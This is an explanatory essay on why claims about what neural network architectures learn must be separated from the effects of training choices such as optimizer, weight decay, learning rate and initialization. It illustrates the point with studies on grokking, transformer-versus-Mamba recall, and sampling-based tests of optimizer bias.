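# Separating the effects of architecture from the effects of training in claims about what neural networks learn

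## Architecture, training recipe and learned mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies how the network should arrive at its answers, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out, work known as mechanistic interpretability. Many of their studies compare designs. A paper may report that two kinds of network solve a task in different ways and credit the difference to the design. But the networks have usually been trained differently too, and a change in training alone can alter what a network learns.

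*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into its architecture, its data, its task (the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce) and its learning rule. Architecture means the structure of the network, including its width and depth, the connections between its layers and the operations they perform. The training recipe is everything an experimenter chooses about training apart from architecture and data, such as the optimizer, the batch size and the length of the run. All of this is in place before training starts. Training sets only the weights, and with them the learned mechanism, the internal computation or representation by which the trained network produces its outputs.

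### Three kinds of network

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest. It takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function σ (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and repeats this for as many layers as it has. With one hidden layer the whole network is

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the matrices W and the constants b are what training adjusts.

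A transformer represents each token in a sequence, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence. They compute a query, a key and a value for each position, and the more closely one position's query matches the key of another position it has access to, the more of that other position's value is passed to it. An MLP then transforms each position separately. Both components add their output to the existing numbers, so the numbers at any depth are the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Since every standard transformer contains MLPs, "an MLP" in a study that compares one with "a transformer" means an MLP without attention.

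A recurrent network reads a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token using the previous state and the new input. State-space models such as Mamba are modern recurrent networks. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, call a model recurrent if it generates text with constant memory and in time proportional to the text's length. In principle, recurrence differs sharply from attention. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes transformers as keeping past tokens for direct access and state-space models as compressing the past.

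That is a good reason to expect different mechanisms, but it doesn't prove they differ. An architecture limits what a network can represent without determining what the network learns within those limits.

### The training recipe

Training starts from random weights. The initialization is the rule for drawing them, including how large they are. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, so one run per architecture cannot show whether a difference between architectures is larger than the usual variation between seeds.

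At each step the optimizer computes the gradient *g*, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples and moves each weight θ the other way, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. A schedule varies η over the run, typically with a short rise at the start and a long decline after it. Weight decay is a form of regularization, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions: it shrinks every weight a little at each step, with a strength written λ. Together:

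SGD: θ ← θ − ηg − ηλθ

AdamW: θ ← θ − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ

AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and another, *v*, of the gradient's square. It divides *m* by √*v* + ε, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to fix a flaw in the earlier optimizer Adam. Common implementations of Adam added weight decay to the gradient, so the division scaled the decay too, and weights with large gradients decayed less than the rest. AdamW applies the decay outside the division.

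The last term is the same in both formulas, but the same λ has a different effect under each optimizer. For a weight of 0.5 with a steady gradient of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, SGD moves the weight by 0.001η through the gradient and by 0.05η through decay, so decay is fifty times stronger. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which turns 0.001 into roughly 1. The gradient step is then about η, twenty times larger than the decay. Two networks reported with λ = 0.1, one trained under each optimizer, have therefore not received the same regularization.

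Different versions of AdamW also scale weight decay differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as above, and gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version leaves the base learning rate out of that term. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same λ therefore gives a decay a thousand times stronger in their version.

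The choice of optimizer can affect a network's internals as well as its training speed. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small MLP on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after the other. They did this separately with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that also takes into account how weights affect one another's gradients, keeping the architecture, data and initial weights the same. The network trained with Shampoo confined its internal activity to fewer dimensions than the other two did. This is one small network, and the number of dimensions is a coarse property, but the result shows that a difference in internals need not come from architecture.

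### What a claim about a mechanism looks like

Much of the work on this question uses modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, for example, *p* is 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols. Experimenters train it on part of the addition table and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on tables of this kind can begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, an effect they called grokking. In one run on modular division, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy on unseen ones. The delay depends heavily on weight decay, among other settings.

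Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with AdamW and λ = 1. According to their account, the network turns each input into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, combines them by the school identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

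and scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(w(a+b−c)). That score peaks when *c* is the right remainder. With several frequencies added up, the peaks coincide only there. In the main network they found five such frequencies. When they removed those five, accuracy fell to chance; when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

This is about as complete as mechanism claims get. It specifies a computation and the parts of the network that perform it, and includes a prediction about damage that the researchers could test. Researchers show that a network uses a part through ablation, which means removing or overwriting the part to see what changes. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity (the behaviour suffers without the part) from sufficiency (the part alone reproduces it). They report that circuits, the sets of components researchers identify in this way, typically account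 for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Probing gives weaker evidence. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the network's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and a probe could still read the correct answer from the activations.

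Another approach compares representations directly, by scoring how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. It needs no theory of what either network does, which makes it suitable for comparing architectures but also means it cannot establish that the networks compute anything in the same way. Simon and colleagues review many findings of similar representations across architectures, and note recent work in which the apparent convergence depends on the choice of similarity measure.

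Ablation does not settle the question either. Barez and colleagues describe three successive papers on networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition, and report that the later papers found the earlier explanations incomplete.

Research on in-context learning offers a good example of a claim about architectures. In-context learning is the ability of a trained network to pick up a pattern from its input and use it without any change to its weights. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a minimal version in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. The input lists pairs of a key and a value, then repeats one key, and the network must supply its value. They corrupted the key in the list, which made the question unanswerable, and then copied the original activation back at a single position between the first and second layers.

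In their widest transformer, a copy at the *value's* position raised the probability of the right answer from about 5% to 100%, while a copy at the final, repeated key had no effect. In the widest Mamba, a copy at the value's position had no effect, while one at the final key restored the full 90% that the undamaged network had reached. So the transformer had by then stored the key alongside its value, a mechanism known as induction, while Mamba had already carried the information it needed to the end of the sequence. Later interventions inside Mamba's layers showed that a short convolution, which mixes a few neighbouring tokens, was associating keys with values, and the paper calls this a form of induction too.

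Arora and colleagues tried learning rates across a thousandfold range for each architecture, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. They didn't use weight decay in any run, so their experiments don't show what either architecture would learn with it.

### Confounding and interaction

Suppose a laboratory habitually trains architecture A with strong weight decay and architecture B with weak weight decay. It trains 100 networks of each and finds some mechanism M in 90 of the A networks and 20 of the B networks. These results do not establish that A favours M, because each of the three hypothetical cases in the table would have produced them.

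| Networks with M, out of 100 | A, strong decay (run) | A, weak decay (not run) | B, strong decay (not run) | B, weak decay (run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only weight decay matters | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Only architecture matters | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| M is common only with A and strong decay together | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The comparison is confounded because a second cause varies along with architecture, so the difference cannot be attributed to either. More seeds would estimate the 90 and the 20 more precisely but would not rule out any of the three rows, whereas the two missing sets of runs would distinguish between them. Confounding can also hide an effect. If strong decay encouraged M and architecture A discouraged it, the two effects might cancel, and the laboratory would report that architecture makes no difference.

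The bottom row of the table shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of architecture depends on the recipe. Under strong weight decay, 70 more networks in a hundred learn M with A than with B, but under weak decay there is no difference. People confuse interactions with confounding because both involve architecture and recipe at once. Better runs remove confounding, which is a defect in how the runs were chosen, but they reveal an interaction, because it is a property of the networks. The claim "A favours M" should therefore be narrowed to "A favours M under strong weight decay". Which recipe, or pair of recipes, a comparison ought to use is a separate decision.

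Someone choosing an architecture because they want M, perhaps because it is easy to inspect or monitor, would act differently on each row. If only weight decay matters, switching to A doesn't help, and it is easier to keep B and raise λ. If only architecture matters, A is the right choice at either setting of λ. If the two interact, A learns M only with strong weight decay, so an engineer who adopts A and then lowers λ to improve a benchmark score will lose M, perhaps without noticing.

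The same question comes up when researchers test whether a finding from one model family holds in another. Paulo and colleagues tried several interpretability methods from transformers on recurrent models, and most of them worked. One method was steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. Steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. They chose two models with the same pretraining dataset, so a difference in data cannot explain the gap. But different teams pretrained the models and may have used different learning rates or weight decay. Recurrence may explain part of the gap, but comparing these two models cannot show how much.

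Claims that different architectures learn the same features need the same scrutiny. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model have a strong match in Pythia, a small transformer. The features were extracted with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many rarely active parts. But the Mamba model had 24 layers and Pythia had 6, and the autoencoders had 12,288 features for one model and 32,768 for the other. A "strong" match meant an overlap above 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the best pair reached only 0.41, and there was no baseline for the overlap expected by chance. It is hard to conclude from this whether architecture affects which features a model learns.

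Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which a transformer uses sines and cosines, is an obvious one to apply to other architectures. They trained the transformer with weight decay λ = 1, and in their experiments grokking did not occur without regularization. If an MLP trained with little or no weight decay did not use sines and cosines, the lack of attention layers would be only one possible cause, and the weaker weight decay would be another.

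## Deciding which architecture effect a claim is about

When the effect of architecture depends on the training recipe, two laboratories can run unconfounded comparisons of the same two architectures and reach opposite conclusions. This can happen because they held different recipes fixed, or because one of them tuned the recipe separately for each network. A claim about an architecture is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which recipe the networks shared or says that each was tuned separately.

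### Three contrasts and an example

Write Y(a, h, s) for the outcome of one training run with architecture *a*, recipe *h* and seed *s*. The outcome can be a test score, or it can be 1 if the network has learned some mechanism and 0 if it hasn't. Averaging over seeds gives μ(a, h), the typical outcome for that architecture under that recipe. "The effect of using B instead of A" can then mean any of the following:

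Fixed-recipe contrast at h: μ(B, h) − μ(A, h)

Best-recipe contrast: μ(B, h_B) − μ(A, h_A), where h_A and h_B are the recipes that suit A and B best

Average contrast: Σ π(h) [μ(B, h) − μ(A, h)], where π(h) is the weight given to recipe h and the weights add up to 1

Here are some invented scores for two architectures and two recipes.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Best recipe for each | Average, equal weights |
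|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| B − A | −30 | +30 | −10 | 0 |

All four numbers in the bottom row are correct. Someone who cannot change the recipe, perhaps because it is built into a large body of training code, needs the fixed-recipe contrast for that recipe. Under recipe 1, switching to B loses 30 points. Twenty of those points come from training B with the recipe that suits it less, so someone free to tune would lose only 10. This 10-point difference is the best-recipe contrast, which is the one to use when choosing an architecture for a new project.

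The average contrast predicts the typical result across people who train in different ways. It depends on the weight given to each recipe. If 80% of these people use recipe 1, the average is −18 instead of 0. Architecture can matter even when the average is zero, since here it shifts the score by 30 points under either recipe.

For mechanisms, the criterion for the "best" recipe is usually not the outcome of interest. Experimenters tune for accuracy or loss and then look for the mechanism. Suppose B learns mechanism M in 85% of runs under recipe 1 and 10% under recipe 2, while A learns it in 60% under recipe 1. Tuning for the scores above puts A on recipe 1 and B on recipe 2, so the best-recipe contrast for M (B minus A) is −50 points. This doesn't mean that B is bad at learning M, because B learns it readily under recipe 1, which tuning for accuracy would not select for B.

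### When the same settings are not the same treatment

Identical training settings can act differently on different networks, so the fixed-recipe contrast is less simple than it looks. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a single training example, which requires x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit. Gradient descent starting from zero arrives at (0.4, 0.8), the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the model instead stores y₁ and y₂, uses their squares as x₁ and x₂, and starts from values very close to zero. The same optimizer with the same small learning rate then ends near (0, 1), the non-negative fitting pair with the smallest sum.

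Both models can represent every non-negative pair, but one ends up using both inputs and the other ignores the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the general version of this result and explains that squaring changes the coordinates in which gradient descent runs, and so changes which of the fitting solutions training selects. Something similar can happen between real architectures. Convolutional networks apply one small set of weights at every position of an image or sequence. If they and fully connected networks both lack nonlinear steps, the two can represent the same linear functions, but *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that training can favour different functions in each.

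Pascanu and colleagues go further and argue that some changes of architecture are equivalent to changes of optimizer. Their example is Powerpropagation, which replaces each weight θ with a power of a stored number. If θ = φ², a gradient step on φ moves θ by about 4θ times as much as an ordinary step would. A weight of 0.01 therefore moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, and the trained network is sparse, with most of its weights near zero. An optimizer that scales each step by a power of the weight's size could produce the same behaviour without any change to the network, so the same effect could be reported as a new architecture or as a new optimizer.

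The method also loses much of its effect under standard Adam because of the way Adam rescales gradients, so the effect of the same change to the network depends on the optimizer. Architectures can also differ in the range of learning rates at which they train well. Comparing architectures under one fixed training recipe is still useful to someone who will reuse that recipe, but using the same settings does not guarantee that only the architecture differed.

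### Matching runs on steps, compute or loss

Experimenters often try to make a comparison fairer by matching the runs on a quantity such as training steps or compute. If they match steps, both networks get the same number of updates and, with the same batch size, the same amount of data, but the network that needs more computation per step uses more in total. If they match compute, the network that needs less computation per step trains for more steps. Both rules are legitimate, and they can lead to different conclusions. In both cases the experimenter sets the limit before training, so it is part of the training recipe.

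Final loss is a result of training, and architecture is one of its causes. Comparing only networks that reach a given loss is therefore what statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable, and it can make architecture appear to affect what networks learn when it doesn't. Suppose a mechanism always appears in either architecture when the learning rate is high, and never when it is low. A laboratory trains 100 networks of each architecture, half at each rate, so 50% of each group has the mechanism. Architecture A reaches the target loss at either rate, but B reaches it only at the high one. If the laboratory keeps only the runs that reached the target, 50% of the A networks and 100% of the B networks have the mechanism, so a difference in how easily the networks train looks like a difference in what they learn.

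Dropping failed runs is the same operation. Studies of mechanisms can hardly avoid it, since they need networks that solve the task in order to explain how they solve it. It does little harm if nearly every run of both architectures succeeds. Otherwise, the share of successful runs should be reported with the result.

The same mistake can occur in a regression that includes every run. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) uses a regression on 4,084 small networks to estimate the independent effect of each factor on whether training succeeded. Adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, multiplied the odds of success by 5.47 compared with a plain MLP. But the regression also included how the geometry of each network's representations changed during training, and one pattern of change multiplied the odds by 4.59. If skip connections make that pattern more common,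 the regression attributes part of their benefit to the pattern, and 5.47 is not the full effect of adding them.

Networks with equal losses can also learn different functions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four architectures to forecast stock volatility: an MLP, a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its state). They trained each with SGD, with Adam and with Muon, a recent optimizer that treats a weight matrix as a whole, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every combination. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in test error.

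They then retrained each architecture with different optimizers, keeping the initial weights and data order the same. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimizer moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeating a run did. The forecasts differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, although the size of that error differed by less than 0.7%. Volatility is so noisy that a simple linear model beat all twelve combinations, and this noise leaves unusually wide room for different functions to get the same score. Still, matching these networks on test error would have done very little to match what they had learned.

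### Whether ease of training is part of the effect

Some architectures are hard to train, and researchers disagree about whether a comparison should correct for this. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, made an early case for correcting. Gated recurrent networks such as the LSTM had been outperforming plain ones, and it was unclear whether they could compute more or were just easier to train. Collins and colleagues tuned every architecture separately for each task and size, typically with hundreds to thousands of full training runs, and measured how many random labels a network could memorize. All the architectures stored roughly five bits per parameter. Plain networks stored slightly more than gated ones but were much harder to train, so the researchers attributed the advantage of gates in earlier comparisons almost entirely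 to training.

A later case involves transformers, which had done badly on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of classification tasks with long inputs. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) reports that a transformer trained from random weights averaged 74.28% over six tasks, against 86.09% for the state-space model S4. When the researchers pretrained both networks to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs before training them on the labels, the averages rose to 86.21% and 86.75%. The fixed-recipe contrast shrank from 11.8 points to half a point without any extra data. Longer training doesn't explain this, because the networks trained from scratch had stopped improving and the gains persisted when the researchers equalized the compute.

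These results favour treating training difficulty as a nuisance factor. It would have been wrong to infer from the first pair of scores that attention cannot handle long-range structure, since changing the training recipe alone fixed the problem.

On the other hand, networks are normally trained before they are used. Designers add gates and skip connections largely to make training work, so a comparison that uses thousands of tuning runs to make up for their absence leaves out much of their benefit. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach. Recurrent networks can in principle compute any computable function, but gradients that fade over long sequences may prevent training from finding some of them.

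Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim specifies a contrast. A claim about what an architecture can do calls for a best-recipe contrast with a generous search, which treats difficulty of training as noise. That difficulty is part of the effect when the claim is about what people will get from the architecture in practice, so the contrast should use the recipes they use. Claims about learned mechanisms are harder to match to a contrast, because a mechanism exists only as the product of training. The most useful test for them is whether the difference remains when each architecture has a recipe under which it trains well.

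### Does the optimizer change the kind of solution?

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer affects the kind of solution a network reaches as well as the speed of training, so the choice of recipe can still matter once both networks have converged. Besides the experiment with scrambled digits, they trained a two-layer network on pairs of digits in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs and represented different digits more distinctly. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. Pascanu and colleagues offer these experiments as illustrations, closer to thought experiments than to a systematic test.

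Cortesi and colleagues provide stronger support, with separate tuning and many repeated runs. They also found that the optimizer's influence depends on the architecture. Predictions from MLPs trained with Adam and MLPs trained with Muon were 2.08 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs with one optimizer. For transformers, the ratio was 1.13, and on a stricter version of the measure the researchers could not distinguish the optimizer's effect from variation between runs.

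*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compares the effects of architecture and optimizer in a GPT-2 model with 160 million parameters. The experiment halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, from 12 to 6 without changing the parameter count, and measured an exponent that describes how the spectrum of the model's representations scales. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the gain from changing the optimizer was larger than the shift from halving the heads. Halving the heads also changed which optimizer performed best. But this is a mild architectural change, and removing attention altogether might have a much larger effect.

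One objection is that a better optimizer may simply fit the data better. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports better-organized representations with Muon than with Adam in small networks trained to reproduce an image. But Muon also reached a lower training loss, and the paper attributes the better representations to this better fit. That explanation is less plausible for the volatility forecasts, where test errors were nearly equal. Comparing only runs with equal loss would not settle the question, for the reason already given.

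The strongest reply to Pascanu and colleagues is that one can predict what training finds without considering the optimizer at all. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), start from the probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes the function *f*. These probabilities are extremely uneven, and simple functions are far more likely than complex ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each function once the network has fitted a training set S:

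P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S | f) measures how well *f* fits the data, and no optimizer is involved. For tasks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, the researchers calculated how complex the resulting functions should be and compared this prediction with networks trained by SGD. The 2023 version of the paper describes tests over a thousand initializations and training sets, in which the prediction was accurate. If this holds generally, the preference for simple solutions exists before SGD training begins.

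That is good evidence that SGD adds little to the *complexity* of what a network learns on these tasks, but Pascanu and colleagues could still be right about mechanisms. Two functions can be equally complex and still differ, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Agreement with SGD also doesn't imply agreement with Shampoo. Mingard and colleagues attribute P(f) to the architecture, but they vary P(f) by changing the scale of the random weights, and larger weights made complex functions much more likely. The scale of the initial weights is part of the training recipe, so the effect they attribute to architecture is partly an effect of initialization.

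### Finding networks without gradient descent

A more direct test removes the optimizer. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeatedly drew random weights and kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly, a procedure known as Guess and Check. They trained other networks with SGD until these also made no training errors, then compared the two groups' accuracy on new images. If widening the network helps both groups equally, the benefit comes from the architecture. If it helps only the SGD group, the benefit requires the optimizer.

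In terms of the contrasts above, Guess and Check is one more recipe, with its own choice of random weights. The part that Peleg and Hein credit to SGD is the difference between two fixed-recipe contrasts:

[μ(wide, SGD) − μ(narrow, SGD)] − [μ(wide, sampling) − μ(narrow, sampling)]

This is an interaction between architecture and recipe. Sampling provides a reference point for it, but does not show what an architecture does without a recipe.

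The method takes a lot of compute. A function that assigned one of two labels at random would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 images about once in four billion. The experiments therefore used two classes and usually no more than 32 training images. The researchers mainly used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and repeated the comparisons with an MLP and a small ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections.

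An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues concluded that sampled networks generalize about as well as trained ones, which would make the optimizer a minor factor. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result, then showed that a poor choice of initial weights had hidden most of the optimizer's contribution. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and sampling reached 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once every training image is classified correctly, and SGD practically stops. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Sampling did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications.

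With that corrected, wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, while width made little difference to sampled networks. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers made sampled networks worse, and SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed about the same, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. This second attribution is less exact than the first, because on the easiest digits SGD compensated for the added depth and sampling did not.

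The study also shows that conclusions drawn from matching networks on loss can depend on how the loss is normalized. Once a network of this type classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any of its classifications, so comparing losses requires some normalization. Chiang and colleagues had divided the outputs by the size of the weights and found that, at equal loss, wider sampled networks generalized better. Peleg and Hein divided by how steeply the output changes with the input and found that, at equal loss, wider networks generalized worse. Without matching on loss, there was no difference in generalization, and all three results came from the same sampled networks.

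Later work complicates the division of credit between architecture and training. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices must recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that sampling gets worse with width, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. They also proved that sampling gets better with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. Gradient descent did well throughout the 2025 paper's experiments with linear networks. The proof about depth assumes a network with no nonlinearity and a hidden matrix of the simplest kind, so it does not refute Peleg and Hein's experiments, but it does show that the architectural effect of depth is not always harmful.

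The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the results of sampling without waiting for lucky draws. This let them use ten classes and up to 600 training images, but only with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. For their basic network on handwritten digits, gradient descent led sampling by 58.7% to 28.5% with 30 images, and by 88.5% to 75.0% with 600. The gap generally shrank with more data in the other cases too, though not at every step.

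Width now helped sampled networks in five of six comparisons. On handwritten digits, doubling the hidden layer added a little over 2 points under sampling and less than 1 under gradient descent. On images of clothing, the gain was larger under gradient descent. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but they still do not support a general rule that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Peleg and Hein's attribution of that benefit to the optimizer holds for their networks with very little data.

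### Learning the initial weights

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) kept gradient descent but changed the initial weights. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks and adjusts its initial weights until it can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. If architectures differ mainly because random weights are a worse starting point for some than for others, good initial weights should shrink the differences. The study compared meta-learning with ordinary training from random weights across 430 models, including MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, on three types of task.

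When networks started from meta-learned weights, the differences between architectures shrank in concept learning, where the network must infer a category from labelled examples. Not all of them shrank on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. There, with meta-learned weights, the best architecture, the convolutional network, scored 0.949 and the worst, the LSTM, scored 0.260. Some apparent effects of architecture are therefore effects of the initial weights, but others remain when the initial weights are fitted to the architecture.

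The study cannot show that initial weights alone closed the gaps. Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD, which learns a step size for each weight along with the initial weights, so both changed together. The meta-learned networks had also learned from many related tasks that the ordinary networks never saw. The ordinary networks all used the same AdamW recipe, without tuning for each architecture. Tuning it might have closed part of the gap without meta-learning.

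## Tuning the learning rate for each architecture

A badly chosen learning rate can stop a network from learning a task. An experimenter who trains two architectures at the same rate, or tries only a few rates for each, may mistake a poor choice of rate for a limit of the architecture. The usual precaution is a grid search, which involves training each architecture at several preset rates and keeping the best.

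A grid search can still miss the learning rates that work for one architecture. Suppose the grid goes up in factors of ten: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01. Architecture A trains well over a thirtyfold range of rates, so at least one of these values works. Architecture B trains only within a twofold range. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, B's range covers 30% of the distance between neighbouring grid values on a log scale, and if it is equally likely to lie anywhere, the grid has a 30% chance of hitting it. When the grid misses, A solves the task and B doesn't, and running more seeds only makes this difference look more reliable. A grid with four values per factor of ten, each about 1.8 times the last, would always hit B's range.

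### Associative recall

Something very similar happened with associative recall, the key-and-value task from Arora, Rathi and colleagues' experiments. A model that sees A 6 I 9 C 7 and then C should answer 7. The multi-query version asks for several values per sequence and uses a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. Researchers use it as a test that takes little compute because scores on it correlate well with language modelling performance.

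Transformers typically solve it by induction, which takes a pair of attention heads in different layers, known as induction heads. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding 7 also carries a trace of C. When C comes up again, the later head looks for a position with that trace and copies the token it finds there. A state-space model cannot look back like this, since its output *y* at each token *x* depends on the past only through its state *h*:

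h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

In Mamba, the matrices A, B and C depend on the current token, which lets the network learn what to store and what to forget. But whatever it will need later has to fit into *h*.

*Zoology*, a 2023 study by Simran Arora and colleagues, concluded from theory and experiments that recurrent models solve the multi-query task only when their width is roughly equal to the sequence length. Attention solved it at every size. This looked like a clear effect of architecture, apparently because the recurrent state was too small to hold the information the task requires.

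Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that the choice of learning rates had affected *Zoology*'s results. They ran *Zoology*'s code with its original learning rates, and then with a finer grid of them. Their experiments on recall and copying took over 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours. For recall, they used sequences of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, containing 4, 8, 16 and 64 pairs, and widths from 64 to 2,048. They trained every network for 50 passes through the data, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, and repeated each configuration with three seeds.

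With two layers, attention solved the task across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, a model built on long convolutions, scored close to zero at most rates but jumped to near their best at a few, some of which fell between the values in the older grid. On the finer grid, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. Luck would not lift accuracy from near zero to near perfect across three seeds, even though Okpekpe and Orvieto reported the best score over all rates and a finer grid gives more chances of a lucky one. The finer grid reversed the result that *Zoology*'s grid gives for Mamba, not a published figure, because *Zoology*'s official results did not include Mamba.

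Hyena improved too, but at small widths it remained well behind attention. With one layer and sequences of 256 tokens, the narrowest Hyena that solved the task had a width of 1,024, while Mamba needed only 64. *Zoology*'s rule about width therefore still describes Hyena fairly well. A finer grid might change that, since any grid can miss a range of learning rates that work if the range is narrower than the grid's spacing.

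One-layer networks also revealed a difference in the opposite direction.

| One-layer network | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Attention with a convolution on keys only, or on values only | 99% |
| Attention with a convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gating | 98% |

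Widening one-layer attention to 2,048 did not help. This fits the account of induction heads, which need one layer to mark each position with the token before it and another to search for the mark. A short convolution on attention's key vectors mixes each position with the one before it, so the marking happens within the same layer, and this small change of architecture accounts for 97 points.

### Copying

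In the copying task, the network must reproduce its whole input after a marker. Jelassi and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers are better at this than state-space models, because the state needed for copying grows in proportion to the string's length. Okpekpe and Orvieto again found that Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range of learning rates, while the transformer succeeded over a wide one.

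The shape of the network also mattered. A transformer with 12 layers, a width of 1,024 and 150 million parameters copied perfectly. A Mamba model with the same depth and width has only 80 million parameters, and it scored 0%. Doubling its depth increased its size to 150 million parameters and its score to 16%. Widening it to 1,408 instead gave the same parameter count and a score of 100%. Mamba therefore copied worse than a transformer of equal size when the extra parameters were used for depth, but not when they were used for width. A 24-layer network may also need a different learning rate from a 12-layer one, so the 16% reflects depth alone only if the learning rate was tuned separately for the deeper network.

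### What the recall results imply about the mechanism

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train and much less in what they can express. Their results support this for Mamba on recall, but do not show that Mamba's memory is unlimited.

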